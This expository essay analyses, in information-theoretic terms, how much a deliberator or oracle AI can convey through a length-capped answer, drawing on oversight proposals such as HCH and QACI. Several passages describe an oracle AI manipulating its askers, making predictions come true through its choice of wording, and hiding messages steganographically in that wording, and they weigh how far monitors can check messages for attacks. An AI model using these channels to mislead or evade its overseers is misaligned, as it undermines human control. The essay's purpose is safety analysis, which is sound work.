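# How much an idealized deliberator can communicate through a length-limited answer

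## The arrangement: a question, a deliberator and a limited answer

Several proposals for making powerful AI systems safe share a structure. One party, the *asker*, sends a question and acts on the reply. Another party, the *deliberator*, thinks about the question and sends a reply that may not exceed a fixed length. In some proposals the asker is an AI that consults a person, or a simulation of a person, about what it ought to do. In others the askers are people, and the deliberator is an AI that they do not trust with anything beyond answering. In both cases it matters how much the reply can convey and how much protection the limit gives.

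Suppose a foundation has a list of 1,024 research projects and money for one of them. It sends the list to a deliberator, which may reply with ten binary digits. Ten digits have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so every project can have its own code, but there is no room left for a reason, a second choice or a warning that the whole list is poor. The example combines two cases from *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017). In one, the asker wants to know which research project is most likely to succeed. In the other, the question has 1,024 possible answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke also note that a foundation that funds only the recommended project has nothing to compare it with. They suggest funding a second project, drawn at random from the list, and rewarding the deliberator according to how much better its pick turns out.

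The deliberator may be a real overseer, a person who reads an AI's request and answers it. It may be a tree of simulated copies of one person, as in HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"). Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) defines HCH as a person who can consult a copy of themselves, who can consult another copy, and so on. The deliberator may also be a simulated past user, as in QACI (the question-answer counterfactual interval). QACI is a proposal to define an AI's goal by the file a past user would have returned in answer to a different question. Finally, the deliberator may be an oracle AI, which is confined to answering questions.

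HCH and QACI both call for an *idealized deliberator*, imagined to have far more time, help or knowledge than any real person. The extra thought does not make the answer longer. If the limit is ten digits, a foundation that consults a million simulated experts for a thousand years still gets ten digits, though they are presumably better chosen.

### Bits, entropy and the two limits

The unit of measurement comes from Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the founding paper of information theory. Shannon set aside the meaning of messages because what matters to an engineer is that the sender picks one message from a set of possible messages. The natural measure of that choice is the logarithm of the size of the set. A *bit* is the information in one choice between two equally likely possibilities. Shannon gave the example of a relay, a switch with two stable positions,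 which stores one bit. Each further relay doubles the number of possible states and adds one bit. The same arithmetic applies in reverse to the foundation's list, which ten halvings reduce from 1,024 projects to one.

All this assumes that the asker finds every reply equally likely. Where some replies are more likely than others, the measure is *entropy*, the average information in a reply:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

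Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possible reply. Suppose the foundation thinks there is an even chance that the deliberator will name Project 1, and considers the remaining 1,023 projects equally likely. A reply of Project 1 then carries one bit, while any other reply, being much less likely, carries about 11. The average is about 6 bits, although the reply still takes up ten binary digits. Ten digits can carry at most ten bits on average, and how far the average falls below that depends on the asker's expectations.

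A real overseer's answers can convey much less information than their length allows. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Users can only approve or refuse, so each answer could carry one bit. At that approval rate, an approval gives the agent about 0.04 bits and a refusal about 5, for an average (the entropy) of only about 0.19 bits. This calculation treats all prompts alike, and an agent that could tell which commands its user tends to refuse would learn even less on average. Anthropic read the figure as a sign that manual review can become a habit, but acknowledged that most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands.

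The *answer cap* is the largest number of bits an answer may contain. Whoever sets the cap has to count every reply that the asker could tell apart. If the foundation accepts any string of *up to* ten binary digits, including the empty string, the deliberator has 2,047 possible replies, and the cap is in effect eleven bits. If the deliberator can also choose to reply on Monday or Tuesday, that choice adds another bit.

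The *total budget* is the number of bits allowed across all the answers in a consultation. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagined an asker who trusts no message longer than five bits but has a question with 1,024 possible answers, and is therefore tempted to ask for the answer in two halves. The cap on each message is then five bits and the total budget is ten, which is enough to name any of the 1,024 answers. A cap without a total budget doesn't limit how much the asker can learn, since the asker can always ask another question. The research organisation Ought described similar bookkeeping in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. Each problem comes with a fixed number of calls to human workers, who have 15 minutes each. A worker who passes on part of the problem also hands over part of the allowance, and whatever the helper uses comes off the worker's own share. Ought counted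 calls rather than bits, but n calls that return at most k bits each return at most nk bits in total.

### What both sides already know

Ten digits are useless to anyone without the list. The list is part of the *shared context*, which is everything the asker and deliberator both already know and the answer therefore need not state. Telegraph companies relied on shared context for the standard greeting telegrams of the 1940s, which Shannon mentions. These telegrams encoded a sentence or two as a short sequence of numbers, and the receiving office could turn the numbers back into a greeting because it had the same table of phrases as the sending office.

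Shannon took the idea much further in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). A subject guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, and Shannon wrote down a dash for each correct guess and the true letter for each wrong one. The subject got 89 of 129 characters right, so more than two thirds of the text became dashes. A receiver can still recover the whole passage with the help of what Shannon called an identical twin of the subject, someone who would make exactly the same guesses. The twin guesses each character in turn, and the receiver keeps the guess if there is a dash and uses the recorded letter if there isn't.

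Claims about how much an answer conveys therefore have to specify what the asker knew beforehand. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025), a mathematical treatment of the feedback that people give to AI systems, defines the capacity of a person's feedback as conditional on the context that everyone can observe. Shared context also lets an answer point to material instead of containing it. Ought relied on this for tasks such as sorting a list of a million items, which no worker could read in 15 minutes. Pointing works only if the receiver can get that material. Ten bits are enough to direct the foundation to one of 1,024 reports in its own archive, but too few to supply a report it doesn't have.

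### How large ordinary answers are

In the guessing experiments, subjects who knew the preceding 100 characters guessed the next one correctly on the first attempt 80 times out of 100. From the full record of guesses, Shannon calculated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, or roughly one. Modern language models give nearly the same figure. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports an average that converts to 3.7 bits per token, the unit of text these models process. A token is three or four characters long, so this is between 0.9 and 1.2 bits per character. The average word has 4.5 letters and a space, so 100 words make about 550 characters and, at one bit per character, carry about 550 bits.

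| Answer | Number of possible answers | Size in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| A rating on a seven-point scale | 7 | 2.8 |
| One project out of 1,024 | 1,024 | 10 |
| 100 words of ordinary English | roughly 2⁵⁵⁰ | about 550 (330 to 715 with Shannon's bounds) |
| A one-gigabyte file | 2⁸ ⁰⁰⁰ ⁰⁰⁰ ⁰⁰⁰ | 8,000,000,000 |

The first three rows and the last cover every reply the format permits, while the row for English covers only ordinary prose. A deliberator who can put any letter or space in each of 550 positions can convey about 2,600 bits, nearly five times as much as in ordinary prose. A cap on words or characters therefore limits information much less than it appears to, unless someone also checks that the text reads like normal English.

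### Where harm can enter

In computer security, an *attack surface* is the set of places where an attacker can get at a system. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) applied the term to the people who supervise AI, on the grounds that debates about human oversight had mostly been about whether it is effective. For a party that only sends and receives messages, the attack surface is the set of messages through which someone could corrupt, mislead or exploit that party. A consultation has three places where this could happen.

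**The question may corrupt the deliberator.** Christiano's *universality and security amplification* defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop behaving cooperatively, and gives the example of a clever argument that persuades an overseer to sabotage the project. Consulting more copies of the overseer doesn't help, because an argument that convinces one will convince them all. In the foundation's case, an applicant could put such an argument in the description of Project 417.

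**The answer may manipulate the asker.** Armstrong and O'Rourke feared that an oracle AI would talk its users into giving it more control through blackmail, bribery or a show of benevolence. A ten-digit answer is too short to argue a case, but the oracle can still use it to name the project whose success would suit it best. An answer can also cause the outcome it predicts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that an oracle built to give the answer most likely to come true may, if it can choose the wording, pick wording that makes the answer come true. This risk applies to grants because money helps most projects, so a forecast of success may turn out right for any of several hundred of them.

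**The wording may carry a hidden message.** Steganography means hiding a message so that nobody suspects it exists. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) contrasts this with cryptography, which makes a message hard to read without concealing that it exists. The paper's method, Calgacus, uses a language model to hide one text inside another of equal length, but much simpler methods would also work. If the foundation accepts a full sentence, "Fund Project 417" and "Project 417 should get the grant" are the same advice. Even if that advice is excellent, a program that sees the correspondence and knows the code can read one extra bit from the choice between them. A ten-digit answer with one code per project removes the choice of wording, although a deliberator who finds two projects equally good can still send a signal by choosing between them.

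A cap on the answer's length narrows the second and third of these openings but not the first, because it does not limit the question. If the foundation describes each project in 100 words, the deliberator reads more than 560,000 bits to send back ten, and any part of what it reads might contain an attack. Protecting the deliberator requires a separate limit on what it reads. Christiano proposed one, in which a group breaks a complicated question into pieces simple enough to be safe for each member. QACI also fixes the length of the question, but for a technical reason. In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, by Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson, the simulated user receives a new question in place of the original, and this replacement makes sense only if both questions have the same number of bits.

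In a tree of copies, the two kinds of limit partly overlap. Each copy reads the answers of the copies it consulted, so a cap on those answers also limits what it reads. The original question at the top of the tree still needs its own limit.

### What a longer answer costs

Each additional bit doubles the number of possible answers. With a cap of ten bits, one person who spends 30 seconds on each possible answer can check them all in about eight and a half hours. At 20 bits, this would take more than four years of 40-hour weeks, and at 550 bits nobody could ever finish. Even these figures are underestimates, because the checker has to assess what each answer refers to. The code for Project 417 is harmless as a string of digits, but deciding whether the project would be dangerous to fund takes much longer than 30 seconds.

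The extra length helps the asker. Twenty bits can name a first and a second choice, while 550 bits can hold a paragraph of reasons that the foundation might test against what it knows. But the longer format permits every message the shorter one did, plus a great many that nobody has examined, so the number of harmful answers can only stay the same or rise. It is harder to say whether their share rises, which would depend on the asker and the subject.

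Christiano roughly estimated how many messages to a careful, well-briefed reader could be checked for attacks. Ten people who each write a test message every 30 seconds produce about two million a year. If they deliberately look for attacks, they should find them at least ten times as often as random sampling would, and perhaps a thousand times as often. A test equivalent to 100 million random messages therefore seemed feasible. Christiano felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ messages to contain no attack and "pretty unsafe" relying on 10³⁰. Picking one message from 10⁸ takes about 27 bits, or five words of English, and picking one from 10³⁰ takes about 100 bits, or eighteen words.

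Both figures are one researcher's intuition. The test is also less reliable when the sender is hostile. Finding no attack in 100 million random messages shows that attacks are rare, but an oracle AI looking for one would not pick its messages at random. Christiano was not sure where between 27 and 100 bits attacks would begin to appear.

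## What one answer of fixed length can convey

How much a reply can accomplish depends mostly on what the asker already knows and can work out from the reply, so even the five words of English that Christiano was willing to rely on may accomplish more than their length suggests.

### Counting replies and weighing them

An answer of n bits can pick out one of at most 2ⁿ messages, and it usually conveys less than n bits because the asker can partly predict it. On average, the asker learns H(answer | context) bits, the entropy of the answer given the shared context. This is the asker's remaining uncertainty about the answer after using everything both sides know.

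The game of twenty questions gives entropy, H, a practical meaning. One player draws an object at random, and the other, knowing how likely each object is, tries to identify it with yes/no questions. *Twenty (simple) questions* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2017) restates the classical result that the best strategy takes at least H questions on average and fewer than H + 1. That strategy follows a Huffman code, which gives likelier objects shorter descriptions.

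For the foundation that sees an even chance of hearing "Project 1" and considers the other 1,023 projects equally likely, the first binary digit of a Huffman code shows whether the answer is Project 1. If it isn't, up to ten more digits identify the project. Half the replies are one digit long and nearly all the rest are eleven, so the average length is about six digits, close to the entropy of about six bits.

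A strict cap of ten bits per answer would rule out this code, because some of its replies are eleven bits long. The cap applies to the longest reply, not to the average length that entropy describes. An asker who expects many consultations could save bits by capping only the total length and letting individual replies vary.

The saving also depends on the asker's expectations being right. Suppose the foundation builds its code around Project 1, but the deliberator is in fact equally likely to name any project. The average reply then takes about 11 digits, one more than the plain ten-digit code. The general formula appears in Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, a study of how far a language model's answers can shrink. If replies follow the distribution P but the code assumes the distribution Q, the average length is the cross-entropy:

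H(P, Q) = −Σ P(x) log₂ Q(x)

Cross-entropy equals H(P) when the predicted distribution matches P and is higher otherwise. Predicting the deliberator's answers better therefore has a similar effect to raising the limit on answer length.

### How far ordinary prose shrinks

For prose, a language model can supply the predictions. In 1951, Shannon imagined a person's identical twin restoring a passage from a record of that person's wrong guesses. Two copies of the same language model can now do the job of the twins. The sender's copy assigns a probability p to each possible next token, and arithmetic coding then encodes the token that comes next in about −log₂ p bits. The receiver's copy makes the same predictions and uses them to recover the text exactly from the bits.

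Rinberg and colleagues tried this on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations between people and language models, using a small open model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, as the predictor. Their baseline was a code that treats all 32,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary as equally likely and so uses about 15 bits per token. The model alone reduced the text to 0.18 of that size. They then sorted the conversations by topic and, for each of ten topics, trained an adapter, a small add-on that tunes the model to one kind of text. With the matching adapter, the ratio fell to 0.09. They repeated the test on WildChat, another collection of conversations, and on Wikipedia.

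| Text | Ratio without adapter | Ratio with matching adapter |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS conversations | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| WildChat conversations | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.176 | 0.148 |

(One sentence in the paper puts the adapters' ratio at about 0.03, but the measurements in its tables are the ones given here.)

An adapter is shared context, so both sides have to know which one to load. Naming one of ten would take 3.3 bits, but this is unnecessary if a program chooses the adapter from the user's question alone. One such program chose the right adapter only 55% of the time, but the compression ratio on the LMSYS conversations was still 0.10. At that ratio, a 200-token reply takes about 290 bits, compared with about 540 without an adapter and 3,000 without a model.

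In the paper's table, all three kinds of text shrink by nearly the same amount without adapters. Adapters helped much more with conversations with language models, perhaps because conversations on one topic resemble each other more than encyclopedia articles do. The paper's conclusion that these conversations are about twice as compressible as Wikipedia comes from comparing conversations compressed with an adapter to Wikipedia compressed without one.

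The two copies of the model must also produce exactly the same probabilities. Different hardware can introduce slight differences, and one mismatch changes every later prediction, so the rest of the message may come out as nonsense. Rinberg and colleagues suggest matching the equipment at both ends, or restarting the code at intervals so that an error corrupts only one block.

Lossless coding preserves every word, which is more than most askers need. Rinberg and colleagues therefore tested a lossy method on 90 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition. Claude Opus, the largest model in the family they used, wrote a full solution to each problem, then shortened it as much as it could while still letting a reader infer the answer. The full solutions compressed to a ratio of 0.073, and choosing the most compressible of ten lowered this to 0.063.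 The short rewrites reached 0.039, or 0.034 with the best of ten.

Rewriting text to be brief makes it harder to predict, because it removes stock phrases such as "Therefore". In an example from Haiku, a smaller Claude model, a solution shrank from about 2,100 characters to about 590. Its compressed size per character nearly doubled, but its total compressed size still fell by about half.

It is less certain how much of the quality survived. To check that a rewrite kept the reasoning, Rinberg and colleagues hid the final answer before asking for the rewrite, then had the model work out the answer again from its own short version. They also found that picking the most compressible candidate gave about the same accuracy as picking one at random. They did not test whether people could follow the short versions, or whether the explanations were still clear and complete. They acknowledge that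 a short version might give away the answer through an incidental clue without preserving the argument. The tasks did not include giving advice, which is the sort of answer a foundation would want.

The AIME results also show that most of the information in a full solution is explanation. Opus's full solutions averaged about 1,080 tokens, so a ratio of 0.034 leaves very roughly 600 bits. But the answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, which takes only ten bits. An asker who trusted the deliberator completely could do without the other 590 or so. Most of those bits carry reasoning that the asker might check. Some record only a choice between equivalent wordings, and these make up the answer's *hidden capacity*, which could carry a secret message.

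### Short answers for long objects

An answer can be much shorter than the thing it supplies. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin pointed out that one can send a short explanation of how to compute π instead of sending its digits. The physicist Charles Bennett gives an example in *Complexity in the Universe*: "Compute pi, throw away the first million digits, and print the next million". This recipe is 75 characters long, or about 75 bits at one bit per character, while sending the digits directly would take 3.3 million bits.

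Algorithmic information theory measures an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. In *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication*, Bédard (2020) writes K(x | z) for the length of the shortest program that outputs x on a computer that already has z. If z is a set of objects that includes x, the program only has to give x's position in the set, which takes log₂ of the number of objects, in bits, plus a fixed overhead. If the computer already has a foundation's archive of 1,024 reports, identifying one of them takes ten bits plus the overhead, regardless of the report's length.

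For any given context and any fixed way of reading replies, a ten-bit reply can still produce at most 1,024 different objects, however long each one is, and the deliberator can choose only among those. Most objects also have no short description. There are so few short programs that fewer than one string in 500 has a description at least ten bits shorter than itself.

It is easy to credit the answer with information that was already in the context. When Bennett presented these ideas, an audience member named Albrecht asked about an operating system that prints the human genome whenever somebody presses "H". Bennett replied that a computer with the whole genome built in could not fairly be called simple. Similarly, a one-bit answer in a consultation can trigger an output of any length if someone has already installed that output on the asker's side, so a safety check on the answer has to include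 whatever it triggers.

### Eleven bits that settle 1,024 questions

The most extreme case comes from the theory of computation. A program *halts* if it finishes instead of running forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can decide which programs halt. Many questions in mathematics amount to whether a particular program halts. *From Philosophy to Program Size* (Chaitin, 2003) gives the example of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program can test these numbers in order and stop if it finds an exception, so the conjecture is true exactly when this program never halts.

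Suppose the foundation has 1,024 programs of this kind and wants to know which ones halt. A separate answer for each program would take 1,024 bits, but Chaitin observed that the *number* of programs that halt is enough. That number lies between 0 and 1,024, which makes 1,025 possibilities, one more than ten bits can represent, so it takes eleven bits. In general, n + 1 bits are enough for 2ⁿ programs.

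Suppose the deliberator reports that 700 of the programs halt. The foundation runs all 1,024 in rotation, one step at a time. Once 700 have finished, it knows that the remaining 324 will run forever.

This stays within the counting limit. The programs finish in a definite order (the rotation settles any ties), so only 1,025 outcomes are possible: none halt, only the first to finish halts, only the first two halt, and so on. The deliberator's number identifies one of these outcomes, and the foundation's own computation generates the rest of the information.

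The drawback is that the foundation has no way to tell how long that computation will take. The 700th program will finish eventually, but after a billion years only 699 might have finished. *Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics* makes the same point about a closely related procedure, in which the waiting time grows faster than any computable function of the number of bits.

The foundation also can't check the number. If the true figure is 701, it will stop too early and wrongly conclude that one program runs forever, although it could discover the mistake by continuing. If the true figure is 699, it will wait forever for a program that never finishes, and the wait alone will never show that anything is wrong.

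A proof is longer than a one-bit answer, but the asker can check it. Another of Chaitin's examples is Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved. It states that xᴺ + yᴺ = zᴺ has no solution in positive whole numbers when N is greater than 2. One bit is enough to report that a program searching for a solution never halts, but an asker who receives only that bit has to take it on trust.

Chaitin took the counting trick as far as it goes. His number Ω (Omega) is the probability that a computer halts when coin tosses supply its program:

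Ω = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over every program p that halts

Here |p| is the length of the program in bits. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the sum from exceeding 1. Tadaki (2009) recounts in *Chaitin Ω numbers and halting problems* that Chaitin introduced Ω in 1975 and showed that its first n bits are enough to determine whether any program of up to n bits halts.

The asker again runs all programs in rotation, and adds 2^(−|p|) to a running total whenever a program p halts. Once the first n bits of the total match those of Ω, no other program of n bits or fewer can halt, because it would push the total above Ω. Ten bits of Ω can therefore replace a table of 2,047 entries, one for every string of up to ten bits. No program much shorter than n bits can produce the first n bits of Ω, so they can't be compressed much further.

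Ω depends on the choice of computer, and for a particular computer it may be possible to find the first bits. Calude, Dinneen and Shu found the first 64 bits of one such number by combining programming with mathematical proof. But no method can keep producing bits indefinitely, because it would then solve the halting problem.

Bennett's concept of *logical depth* measures the work this kind of compression leaves to the asker. An object is deep if its plausible short descriptions all take a long time to expand into the object. A row of zeros is shallow because a tiny program prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow, because it has no description much shorter than itself and a program that contains the string can print it at once.

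*Bridging Computational Notions of Depth* (Bienvenu and Porter, 2024) gives an exact version for infinite sequences. It defines a sequence as strongly deep if, for every computable time limit, the shortest description of its first n digits that works within the limit is longer than the shortest description with no limit, by an amount that grows without bound as n increases. Bennett proved that the full table of which programs halt is strongly deep and that no random sequence is. Ω is random in the required sense, so it is not strongly deep, even though it contains the same information as the table.

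Under Bennett's *slow growth law*, nothing can quickly turn a shallow object into a deep one. No method of recovering the halting table from Ω therefore has a running time that anyone could compute in advance. The table is far longer than the bits of Ω, but the asker can use it immediately. A deliberator with room for 1,024 bits should send the foundation its table of 1,024 verdicts, while one with room for only eleven bits can send the same information in a form that may never be useful. In practice, an answer's useful content is what the asker can extract from it with the time and computers available.

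Bennett also describes a shallow answer that is useful at once. Suppose the asker holds a long string of coin tosses, recorded as 0s and 1s, and the deliberator takes a deep string of the same length and flips each digit wherever the asker's string has a 1. The result looks like more coin tosses and is useless by itself, but the asker can reverse the flips and recover the deep string immediately. The slow growth law still holds, because the answer and the asker's string are deep when taken together. The answer is exactly as long as the deep string, so this method doesn't shorten the message.

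### What each bit is worth

In practice, the foundation cares how much better its chosen project turns out. Suppose project quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and the deliberator always names the best project on the list. A project picked at random, like the second one that Armstrong and O'Rourke suggested funding for comparison, is average in expectation. The table shows how many standard deviations above average the named project should be. Each of the last two columns changes one assumption.

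| Bits | Projects on the list | Perfect judge | Judge whose ratings correlate 0.5 with quality | Perfect judge, exponential distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 32 | 2.07 | 1.03 | 3.06 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.25 | 1.62 | 6.51 |

With a perfect judge and a normal distribution, the first bit is worth 0.56 standard deviations, the fifth 0.30 and the tenth only 0.20. The reason is that outstanding projects become rare very quickly. The share of projects more than z standard deviations above average falls roughly as e^(−z²/2). In a list of 2ⁿ, the best project lies near the point that only about one project exceeds, so 2ⁿ × e^(−z²/2) is about 1. Solving for z gives

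z ≈ √(2n ln 2) ≈ 1.18 √n

This approximation is somewhat too high (3.7 instead of 3.25 for ten bits), but it shows why the gain grows roughly with the square root of the number of bits. Quadrupling the number of bits from 10 to 40 roughly doubles the expected gain, from 3.25 to about 7.1, and would require a list of a trillion projects.

The fourth column is the relevant one for idealized deliberators. If a judge's ratings correlate with true quality at 0.5, the expected gain is half that of a perfect judge at every length. A perfect judge choosing from only twelve projects, which takes 3.6 bits, could do as well as this judge choosing from 1,024. Extra time and knowledge improve the deliberator's judgement, and under a tight cap that may be worth more than extra length. Once judgement is nearly perfect, further gains have to come from a longer list, and so a longer answer.

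All of this assumes that quality is normally distributed. If it follows an exponential distribution, in which exceptional projects are much more common, each further bit adds almost 0.7 standard deviations, so the returns hardly diminish. If quality is spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum, the gain can't exceed 1.73 standard deviations, however long the list is. Grant-makers who believe a few projects matter enormously therefore have more reason to want a long answer than those who think most projects are about equally good.

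Someone also has to write the list, and the asker can do it. For example, a weak AI model could draft N answers, and a stronger one could pick the best in log₂ N bits. Rinberg and colleagues tried this and found that it lengthened the responses enough to cancel the savings from compression, which they regarded as an engineering problem. The choice can't be better than the best draft, so if no draft contains the crucial idea, the stronger model can't convey it by choosing one.

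### When the answer may be wrong

So far every bit has reached the asker as the deliberator meant it, and the deliberator has been right. Suppose instead that each yes/no answer is wrong with probability p, and that "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand. The answer then conveys on average

1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The subtraction is easier to understand by imagining a second person who corrects the mistakes. Over a long series of answers, this person would need H(p) bits per answer to tell the asker which ones were wrong, and the asker doesn't have that information.

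Small error rates reduce the information in an answer more than one might expect. A one-bit answer that is wrong 1% of the time carries 0.92 bits, and one that is wrong 10% of the time carries 0.53. At a 27% error rate, the answer carries only about 0.16 bits, and at 50% it carries no information. Above 50% it becomes informative again, because an asker who knows that the deliberator is usually wrong can do the opposite.

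Mistakes reduce an answer's value by a smaller proportion than they reduce its information. Suppose the foundation is choosing between two projects on the advice of someone who is wrong 27% of the time. If the mistakes are equally likely however far apart the projects are, the expected gain falls from 0.56 standard deviations to 0.26, a loss of just over half, even though 84% of the information is gone. If the mistakes come from noisy judgement, they happen mainly when the projects are nearly equal and choosing the worse one does little harm, so the gain falls only to about 0.37.

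Errors are much more damaging when several digits all have to be right. If the deliberator spells out a ten-digit binary project code and gets each digit wrong 27% of the time, the whole code is correct in only about 4% of cases, and the ten digits carry about 1.6 bits of information. To identify one of 1,024 equally likely projects reliably, the asker would need at least 64 one-digit answers and a good error-correcting code. The mistakes would also have to be independent, which they are not when the deliberator holds a mistaken belief and gives the same wrong answer each time the question is repeated.

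## What a series of yes/no answers can convey and prove

An asker can also collect ten bits one at a time. The foundation numbers its 1,024 projects and asks whether the best one is among the first 512. Each answer halves the list, so ten answers leave a single project. The answer cap is then one bit, and the total budget is ten bits.

### Choosing the next question

The foundation could have written those ten questions in advance by asking for each binary digit of the project's number. *Adaptive* questions, which depend on the answers so far, can lower the average number of questions when some replies are more likely than others. If the foundation thinks there is about a 50% chance that the reply will be "Project 1", it can follow the Huffman code and ask about that project first. No strategy can bring the average number of questions below the entropy of the reply, because each answer carries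 at most one bit.

The questions themselves can be long. The best strategy may involve asking whether the project is on some arbitrary list, and specifying an arbitrary selection from 1,024 projects takes 1,024 bits. Dagan and colleagues proved that two simple kinds of question, "Is the number below c?" and "Is it exactly c?", are enough to identify the project in at most H + 1 questions on average. In their method, the asker checks the most likely project directly if its probability is above 30%, and otherwise chooses the comparison that splits the probability most evenly. Comparisons alone can take more than H + 1 questions. If three projects remain and the middle one is almost certain, the entropy is close to zero, but the asker still needs two comparisons to confirm it.

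Simple questions also help protect the deliberator. There are only about 2,000 of them for a list this long, so one person spending 30 seconds on each could check them all in about 17 hours. Someone would still need to check the project descriptions separately.

### Building a solution that the asker can check

Yes/no answers can also assemble something that isn't on any list. In a *satisfiability* problem, the asker looks for true or false values that meet a set of conditions. Suppose the foundation is considering four projects, A to D, under these conditions:

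- It must fund A or B, but not both.
- A depends on C.
- B depends on D.
- C and D need the same laboratory, so it can't fund both.

It asks one question per project, and each question includes the decisions so far.

| Question | Answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Does any acceptable set include A? | Yes | Fund A |
| Does any include A and B? | No | Reject B |
| Does any include A and C, but not B? | Yes | Fund C |
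| Does any include A, C and D, but not B? | No | Reject D |

The result is A and C, which the foundation can check against the four conditions without trusting anyone. Each question has to take the earlier answers into account because B and D would also be an acceptable set. If the foundation asked separately whether each project belongs to some acceptable set, the answer would be yes for all four, and funding all four would break two of the conditions.

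Computer scientists call this method a search-to-decision reduction. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, mention it as the usual way to extend results about yes/no questions to problems with longer answers. It works for problems of any size. With 300 projects, 300 answers identify one of about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, and a computer can check the result almost instantly.

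The check catches only some lies. If the deliberator falsely answers "no" to the first question, the foundation ends up with B and D, which passes the check. The deliberator has then chosen between two acceptable sets without the foundation noticing. A more serious lie is possible if the foundation begins by asking whether any acceptable set exists. A false "no" would end the consultation with no set to check, whereas the check would catch a false "yes" because the finished set would break a condition.

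### Why a few bits rarely prove that a solution exists

The four answers took as many bits as the solution they spelled out. If a deliberator could prove in ten bits that a 300-project problem has a solution, that would take far fewer bits than spelling the solution out. A single ten-bit message can do this only if the asker could have found the proof without the deliberator, since anyone able to check a ten-bit proof can also try all 1,024 possible proofs.

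In an *interactive proof*, the asker can also ask questions, toss coins and keep the results secret. The asker's work must stay within *polynomial time*, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, while the deliberator may have unlimited computing power. An honest deliberator must convince the asker of a true claim with probability at least 2/3, and no deliberator may convince the asker of a false claim with probability above 1/3.

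A one-bit answer is enough to test some claims. Suppose the deliberator claims that two networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The asker secretly tosses a coin to pick one of them, shuffles its labels and asks which network it started from. If the networks differ, a powerful enough deliberator can always identify the right one, but if they are the same, the shuffled copy fits both equally well and it can only guess. Over ten rounds, the chance of guessing right every time is 1 in 1,024. The asker already knows the correct replies, but it learns that the deliberator can find them too, which is very unlikely unless the networks differ.

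On problems that the asker can't solve alone, ten bits can't give much more certainty than this. Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson (2002) point out in *On Interactive Proofs with a Laconic Prover* that an asker could guess b bits of replies at random and match an honest deliberator's replies with probability 2⁻ᵇ. If false claims passed the test noticeably less often than that, the asker could tell true claims from false ones alone, by running the test many times with random replies.

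Goldreich and Håstad (1997), in *On the Complexity of Interactive Proof with Bounded Communication*, studied how hard a problem can be if a proof of c bits is enough. They proved four theorems about problems of size n.

| Limit on the proof | How the asker could decide alone |
|---|---|
| c coin tosses, and c bits of messages in both directions together | In time 2^O(c) × poly(n) |
| c bits of messages in both directions together | In time 2^O(c) × poly(n), with random sampling |
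| c bits from the deliberator, and the asker keeps no coin tosses secret | In time 2^O(c log c) × poly(n), with random sampling |
| c bits from the deliberator, and secret coin tosses are allowed | As in the row above, but with a subroutine that solves satisfiability problems |

Here O(c) means at most a constant times c, and poly(n) stands for some fixed power of n.

The proofs use a *game tree*, which has a branch for every message either side might send. Its values are calculated backwards from the end of the conversation. The value is the average over the branches where the asker moves, because coin tosses decide the message, and the maximum where the deliberator moves, because a dishonest deliberator would choose the most convincing reply. The value at the root is therefore the best chance any deliberator has of convincing the asker. It is at least 2/3 if the claim is true and at most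 1/3 if it is false, so an asker who can estimate it to within 1/6 can check the claim without a deliberator.

If all the messages together come to ten bits, the tree has at most 2,048 points before the final coin tosses, and a computer can work through it easily. In most consultations, though, the questions are long, so the asker has to sample from its possible questions instead of listing them. This is easy unless the asker keeps some of its coin tosses secret, in which case it has to find tosses that fit the conversation so far, which may itself be a hard search. The last theorem needs the extra subroutine to do this search. The theorem is therefore useless for satisfiability, because the subroutine could solve that problem directly.

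Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson filled this gap. Their simplest result covers proofs in which an honest deliberator *always* convinces the asker of a true claim. They treat the conversation as a game between the deliberator, who wants the asker to accept, and an opponent who sends the asker's messages. The opponent may send any message that some sequence of coin tosses would have produced, and wins if the conversation ends in rejection. Zermelo's theorem in game theory guarantees that one of the two has a winning strategy. This is the deliberator if the claim is true and the opponent if it is false.

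If the deliberator sends ten bits, the opponent's strategy needs one message for each possible string of replies so far. That is at most 2,047 messages, few enough to write down, and anyone can check the list by trying all 1,024 complete strings. The list would prove that the foundation's problem has no solution. The lack of such a proof is what lets a false "no" go undetected. In general, if b bits were enough to prove that a solution exists, a proof that none exists would take roughly 2ᵇ × poly(n) steps to check. If b grew only as fast as the logarithm of n, every unsolvable satisfiability problem would have a reasonably short proof of this. Complexity theorists widely doubt that such proofs always exist, though nobody has ruled it out.

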